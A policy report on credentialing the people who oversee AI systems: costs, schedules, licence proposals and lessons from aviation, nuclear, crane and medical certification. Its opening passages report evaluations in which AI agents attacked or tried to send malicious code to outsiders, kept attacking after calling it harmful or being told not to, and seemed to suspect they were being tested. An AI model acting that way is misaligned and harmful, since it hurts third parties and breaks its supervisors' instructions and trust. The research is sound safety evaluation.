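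The researchers then added evidence that the maintainer was a real person. As the evidence grew, the model more often said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm someone and was out of scope. With all 16 pieces of evidence, it still attacked in every sample. A supervisor who paused the agent to question it could have received a sound answer and then seen the attack continue. When the researchers also explicitly told the model not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

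Harmless runs also needed careful reading, because the outcome alone did not show why a model had held back from attacking. In a wider set of simulated challenges, practical obstacles, such as being unable to get an email account, were mostly what stopped Mythos 5, which made those runs near misses. Opus 5 mostly held back because it reasoned that an attack was harmful or outside its task.

An examination written in early July could not have covered all this, because AISI had never seen such behaviour so clearly before. A version-specific credential might still have helped by lapsing when the new model arrived, forcing someone to reconsider the internet access. But an organisation can require that review without certifying anyone. AISI's remedies are tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a run, which protect outsiders even if a supervisor is inattentive.

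Later models behaved differently. Across 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent and Opus 5.5 in none. Among OpenAI's models the rate rose, from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. A supervisor who had learned from GPT-5.5 that she could give an agent unsupervised internet access would have been badly prepared for its successors.

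These percentages may not predict how the models behave in real work. The newer Anthropic models more often suspected that the exercise was a test of their behaviour, which may explain some or all of their improvement. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tools' results were fabricated, so it might act differently if it believed the setting was real. Anthropic simulated a separate incident involving Mythos 5 and found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions substantially less often, but still at "concerning rates". A supervisor moving to Mythos 5.1 should not treat the 0.3 per cent figure as a reason to monitor it less closely.

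### The AI driver's licence

The main general alternative is a single licence for everyone who uses advanced AI. *The AI Driver’s Licence*, a policy proposal written when GPT-4o was among the leading models, would require users to take an online course and pass a test. It estimates that the course and test would take five to twelve hours. The licence would be inexpensive, and it would be permanent unless new models made it necessary to reassess the risks and training.

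An international body would set the requirements, independent organisations would issue the licences, and governments would audit them. Companies that provide advanced AI would have to check that their users were licensed. The proposal rejects separate classes of licence, like those for cars and lorries, because types of AI change too quickly for the classes to last.

Because new versions arrive so often, the exception for new models could mean constant retraining or none at all, depending on who judges whether a reassessment is due. The proposal acknowledges that a time limit might be wise, and one of its precedents has one. Researchers take a course of about five hours before they can use certain patient data, and the certificate lasts five years.

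The definition of advanced AI is a bigger weakness. The proposal suggests using the high-risk category of the EU's AI Act, which depends largely on what a system is for, so a recruiter using a simple tool to rank applicants would need a licence, while someone using a powerful agent to search for software flaws might not.

The licence is aimed mainly at misuse but would probably do little to prevent it. A person planning a fraud can pass a course on ethics, and the proposal leaves out background checks because they would add cost and delay. A register of licence holders might help investigators afterwards. A system-specific credential would be no better, and could teach a criminal how the system works. Access programmes that check identity and purpose address misuse more directly.

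Both schemes are more useful against accidents. A general course can teach people to limit an agent's permissions and check its sources. But the doctors in the Pakistani trial still showed substantial automation bias after 20 hours of training, so a course of five to twelve hours may not reduce it much. Practice on a particular system prepares people better for that system's known failures, if the employer keeps the practice current.

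Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, largely fall outside the licence because no provider controls access to them. AISI found that filtering a protein model's training data was an effective safeguard but that further training by a user might undo it. An employer could still require its staff to qualify on an open-weight model. A downloaded copy also stays the same until someone changes it, so a version-specific credential could last longer than one for a model that the vendor updates or retires.

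A single licence would be easier to enforce for models that companies host themselves, because the provider could check it when a user logs in. For a system-specific credential, the provider would have to track which version each person had qualified on, and an employer is better placed to do that. People could avoid either requirement by using a service abroad, and according to the proposal itself, a burdensome licence could push users to the black market. Checking a licence at login would also show only who started the agents, and a licensed person might start a thousand of them and then stop supervising.

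## What system-specific credentials cost and who bears it

The largest cost of keeping people qualified is usually their working time. Fees get more attention because somebody receives a bill for them.

### Fees and working time

The clearest breakdown of costs is for American internists. In *A Cost Analysis of the American Board of Internal Medicine's Maintenance-of-Certification Program*, Sandhu, Dudley and Kazi (2015) estimated that recertification would cost the average doctor $23,607 over ten years, of which $2,349 was fees and $21,259 was the value of the doctor's time. According to MDedge's *Maintaining board certification has high hidden cost*, the board had previously suggested a cost of $200 to $400 a year, which roughly matches the fees alone. Across all the board's doctors, the programme would take 32.7 million hours and cost $5.7 billion.

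Nobody had measured those hours, so Sandhu and colleagues assumed 14 in an ordinary year and 42 in an examination year. Their estimates for an individual doctor range from $5,380 to $66,383. They valued each hour at the doctor's normal pay and benefits. If an hour were worth a quarter less, the total would fall to $4.4 billion, and time would still account for most of it.

In the mid-2020s, flight schools commonly advertised type-rating courses for the Boeing 737 or Airbus A320 at roughly $10,000 to $35,000. Airlines can negotiate lower prices, but they also pay pilots during the course, which takes several weeks. Recurrent checks cost less because they take only a few simulator sessions, which two pilots usually share. Hiring a full flight simulator typically costs several hundred dollars an hour.

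Reactor operators spend the most time in training. Southern Nuclear (2021), which runs plants in the southern United States, describes an 18-month initial course, followed by about one week of training for every five weeks for as long as the operator holds the licence. A plant with 40 licensed operators would have seven or eight of them in training at any time.

Official figures for reactor licensing leave most of this out. The NRC's *Final Supporting Statement for 10 CFR Part 55, Operators' Licenses* (2025) estimates that companies and research reactors spend 171,299 hours a year on examinations, records and related paperwork, at a cost of $54.3 million. The estimate excludes the hours operators spend in training and uses a rate of $317 an hour, which is what the NRC charges for its own staff. At the $154 an hour that the NRC used for industry labour in its 2026 analysis of Part 53, the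 cost would be about $26 million.

Crane operators' credentials are much cheaper. In the economic analysis for its crane rule, *Cranes and Derricks in Construction* (2018), OSHA estimated that an employer's evaluation would cost $90.04, for an hour each of the operator's and evaluator's time. For an experienced operator who was only adding a skill, it estimated $22.51, for a quarter of an hour each. An extra certificate from an outside body would have cost $358.13, including a $250 fee. Fees can therefore exceed the cost of time when the test is short and the people taking it earn less than doctors.

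| Scheme | Cost | What it covers | Caution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type rating, large jet (mid-2020s) | Roughly $10,000 to $35,000 | Course and simulator | Advertised prices, without the pilot's pay |
| US reactor operators (2025) | $54.3 million a year for 94 training programmes | Examinations and records | Leaves out operators' training time |
| US internists (2015) | $23,607 each over ten years | Fees and time | Assumed hours |
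| Extra US crane certificate (2018) | $358.13 | Fee and 2.5 hours | Leaves out preparation |
| US crane employer's evaluation (2018) | $90.04 | One hour for two people | Leaves out the idle crane |

Who pays varies even within an industry. Some airlines pay for a new pilot's type rating but require her to repay part of it if she leaves early, while others expect her to already have one. Washington State University's *Frequently asked questions* describes free operator training at its research reactor for students who agree to stay enrolled for a year after getting their licence. An AI overseer might pay no fees but still give up her own time if her employer expected her to study each update in the evening.

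### Two schedules for 200 overseers

Suppose an organisation has 200 overseers who all supervise the same three AI systems, and each system gets six updates a year. If every overseer takes a four-hour recheck after every update, the yearly total is:

200 × 3 × 6 × 4 = 14,400 hours

The organisation could instead give each overseer one four-hour recheck a year on each system, plus a 20-minute briefing for each update:

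(200 × 3 × 4) + (200 × 3 × 6 × ⅓) = 2,400 + 1,200 = 3,600 hours

At 1,800 working hours per person a year, the first schedule takes up the time of eight full-time staff and the second that of two. Other schedules fall in between.

| Schedule | Hours a year | Hours per overseer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recheck after every update | 14,400 | 72 |
| The same for one high-risk system, with annual rechecks and briefings for the other two | 7,200 | 36 |
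| Annual rechecks and briefings, plus an hour's practice after the two biggest updates to each system | 4,800 | 24 |
| Annual rechecks and briefings | 3,600 | 18 |

These totals leave out the examiners. If each overseer had her own evaluator, as in OSHA's crane estimate, the time spent on rechecks would double. Someone also has to write the tests and confirm the right answers. The heaviest schedule needs 18 new tests a year, one for each update, and the lightest needs three.

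Even the heaviest schedule would not measure an individual precisely. At two minutes a case, a four-hour recheck covers 120 cases. If half of them contained seeded errors, the overseer would see 60 errors, fewer than the 83 needed for a fairly reliable test.

### When a recheck pays for itself

Whether a schedule is worth its cost depends on how many more faults it leads overseers to catch, and how much harm each of those faults would have done. It breaks even when the average harm from a missed fault is:

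H = C ÷ (F × g)

C is the yearly cost of the schedule, F is the number of faulty outputs that reach overseers in a year, and g is the increase in the share they catch. If rechecks also make overseers reject more sound outputs, or delay useful updates, those losses belong in C.

For example, suppose an hour costs $100 and the 200 overseers receive 10,000 faulty outputs a year, of which they catch 60 per cent with no scheme. Suppose also that the light schedule raises that to 65 per cent and the heavy one to 67 per cent. The light schedule then costs $360,000 and catches 500 more faults than with no scheme, so it breaks even if catching each one prevents $720 of harm. The heavy schedule costs $1.44 million and catches 700 more than with no scheme, so it breaks even at about $2,060.

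For an organisation choosing between the two schedules, moving from the light one to the heavy one costs another $1.08 million and catches only 200 more faults. The extra rechecks are therefore worthwhile only if those faults would each do more than $5,400 of harm on average.

| Harm per missed fault | Net benefit of light schedule | Net benefit of heavy schedule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $500 | –$110,000 | –$1,090,000 |
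| $3,000 | $1,140,000 | $660,000 |
| $10,000 | $4,640,000 | $5,560,000 |

A clerk whose agent sometimes sends a supplier the wrong form probably belongs in the first row. A missed cancer does more harm than any error in the table, and could justify frequent rechecks if they worked. But the catch rates are invented, and nobody has measured g for any AI system. If rechecks don't raise the catch rate, they aren't justified, however serious the harm. The money might also do more good elsewhere, such as on an automated check of the kind that caught far more dangerous commands than people did in Anthropic's experiment.

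Sandhu and colleagues calculated that recertifying doctors would have to save $2,692 per doctor per year to pay for itself. It is unclear whether recertification saves that much, since a research synthesis cited in *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA* found better outcomes in only 16 of 33 studies.

OSHA searched accident reports from 2009 to 2013 and found three deaths in which the operator didn't know the equipment or the task. One was an ironworker who had trained on his employer's lifts and died on a borrowed one whose drive controls may have been reversed. OSHA estimated that the new evaluation, record-keeping and training duties would cost $1.64 million a year, or about $8.2 million over five years. If the duties prevented one such death in five years, the cost per life would be slightly below the $9 million to $10 million at which US agencies commonly valued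 a life at the time. If they prevented all three, it would be about $2.7 million. The accident reports were sparse, so OSHA may have missed some cases, but an evaluation might not have prevented the ones it found.

OSHA also dropped the requirement to certify operators by lifting capacity, so 71,700 operators did not need another certificate. This produced a one-time saving of $25.7 million, with no known loss of safety.

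### Fewer qualified people

Economists have studied how licensing affects the supply of workers, mainly for whole occupations. In a 2023 paper, Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas used differences between US states to estimate that fully licensing an unlicensed occupation raises wages by about 15 per cent and reduces employment by about 29 per cent. They also estimated that workers and customers together lose 12 per cent of the total value they get from the occupation, and that workers bear most of this loss because of the training they have to complete.

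Looser rules can lower prices without obvious harm. Kleiner and other colleagues found in 2016 that where states gave nurse practitioners more independence from doctors, the price of a routine child health visit was 3 to 16 per cent lower, with no detectable change in infant deaths. But licensing sometimes protects people. Mark Anderson and colleagues found in 2020 that early twentieth-century licensing requirements for American midwives reduced deaths among mothers by about 6 or 7 per cent. Many midwives then had little formal training, so licensing could exclude dangerous ones.

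These percentages don't predict the effect of a four-hour recheck for a radiologist, which is a much smaller barrier than a licence to enter an occupation. The more relevant risk is that system-specific credentials divide existing staff into small groups. Covering one AI tool around the clock takes about five people working 36 hours a week. A hospital with 12 radiologists could cover three tools if everyone were qualified on all of them, but would need about 15 if each were qualified on only one. Radiologists with scarcer credentials could also ask for higher pay.

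Employers may respond to credential requirements by giving the work to fewer people. When the propane industry complained that 40,000 technicians would each need two crane certificates, OSHA replied that only a small part of their work fell under the rule and that a sensible employer would assign it to the same person each time. It counted one operator per establishment, or 8,341 in all. An AI deployer could also assign oversight to a few people, who would then get more practice. But each of them would have more outputs to check, and fewer people could cover when one was ill.

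Small organisations spend more time per overseer on testing, because writing a good test takes about as long for three people as for 200. If a test takes 100 hours to prepare, that is half an hour per overseer in an organisation with 200 overseers and 33 hours per overseer in a hospital with three radiologists. Hospitals could share tests, as reactors share training. According to the NRC, the 94 US power reactors need only 63 training programmes. A shared test would miss problems caused by one hospital's own settings, so each hospital would still have to add a few cases of its own.

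OSHA's rule helps small crane firms by letting them use an outside evaluator, such as a union or a training company. One crane company claimed that evaluating its staff on every crane it owned would cost more than $1 million. OSHA replied that this would take over 11,000 evaluations a year, and that the company had probably misread the rule, which lets one evaluation cover similar cranes.

### Staying with one supplier

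An organisation that replaces a product must pay to qualify its staff again. For the organisation with 200 overseers, a 16-hour initial course on a rival system would take 3,200 hours in total, or $320,000 at $100 an hour. Switching would benefit the organisation only if the rival were better or cheaper by more than that amount. Low-cost airlines often fly a single family of aircraft partly for this reason, and Southwest's rebate agreement with Boeing protected the airline against a similar cost.

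Some of this cost exists with or without a credential. A hospital that changes its AI tool has to teach people the new one, and if the switch cost little, that may mean nobody was taught. But a formal scheme can add to the cost if it gives no credit for what people already know. A radiologist moving from one mammography tool to another should not have to repeat the general training on automation bias. The FAA's differences training and OSHA's quarter-hour evaluations both cover only what is new. An AI scheme could do this with one examination for the class of tools and a short module for each product.

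Making the vendor pay for retraining may be fair, since the vendor decides when to update, and it would discourage needless changes. It would also give the vendor a reason to play down the changes it did make, as Boeing did, so someone independent would have to measure the differences.

### Waiting for people to requalify

Requiring people to pass a test before using a new version would delay improvements. If a programme that screens 100,000 women a year postponed the Transpara update by a month, about three fewer cancers would get the top score, at the rate in the Norwegian screening data. Radiologists might well find those cancers anyway, since all the cancers in the Norwegian study were found at screening. Delaying a security update could be worse, because the old version has a weakness that attackers may already know about.

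Some delay may be justified. If the new version makes different mistakes, a few days of preparation could prevent more harm than the update does, especially when the old version works well. The rule should therefore depend on the update. An organisation could install an urgent fix at once and let people continue under closer supervision until they have practised. US airline rules already give pilots some leeway by counting recurrent training completed a month early or a month late as on time.

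### Developers who certify their own users

The developer of an AI system knows most about how the system fails, and can supply practice cases as soon as it releases a new version. But if the developer also writes the test, it can make the test easy in order to sell more accounts, or require it more often to earn more from testing.

An independent certifying body that depends on renewal fees has little reason to ask whether people need to renew. *Medical specialty certification in the United States*, which is critical of recertification, reports that the fee in general medicine rose from $795 in 2000 to $1,940 in 2014, while a growing number of hospitals required recertification. The higher fees may have paid for better examinations. Kempen (2013), a doctor who opposes the recertification programme, argues in *Maintenance of Certification* that the boards called it voluntary while pressing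 hospitals and insurers to demand it.

Neutral opinions can be hard to find, as the crane industry shows. After OSHA's 2010 rule, two testing organisations that certified by crane type alone questioned the need to certify by lifting capacity. When OSHA later proposed to drop the requirement, the only commenter who disputed the safety of doing so represented a body that certified by capacity. OSHA asked for evidence of a safety benefit and received none, which was a better basis for its decision than either side's opinion.

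For AI, the developer could provide the practice material and disclose known failures, while someone else sets and marks the test. ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people, treats training and certifying the same person as a threat to impartiality. Independent examiners would cost more and might need weeks to prepare for a new version. They are easier to justify for an annual examination than for a short check after each update. The employer could run that check with the developer's cases and some of its own.

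### Cheaper practice and fewer credentials

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has cut the cost of some training by letting plants use a simulator that meets extra requirements. Candidates for a licence once had to make five significant control changes on the plant itself. The commission described how a plant restarting after a long shutdown had to keep interrupting its return to power so that candidates could take turns. An AI developer can often run a second copy of the system for practice without interrupting the one in use, but a realistic copy of the hospital or company around it would be harder to build.

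Larger savings come from deciding that some people don't need the full credential. The pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* argues that operator rules written for large plants can become one of the main costs for small ones. The NRC estimated that the lighter training rules for plants whose safety doesn't rely on their operators would save each company about 2,578 hours a year, or nearly $400,000. Companies that must still license operators individually would save about 806 hours a year, because they can scale the training to the plant. These are the agency's own judgements, made before any plant had operated under the rules.

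The same approach would limit system-specific credentials for AI to people who can stop serious harm and are the last to see an output before it takes effect. A radiologist who decides whether to recall a patient would need one, as would an analyst supervising an agent that can attack real networks, but a clerk whose agent drafts emails would not. Suppose only 40 people in the organisation with 200 overseers had such a role, on one of the three systems. Rechecking them for four hours after every update would take 960 hours a year, about a fifteenth of the time needed to recheck all 200 on all three systems. The organisation would have to keep its list of these roles up to date, because a new permission can make a harmless agent dangerous.
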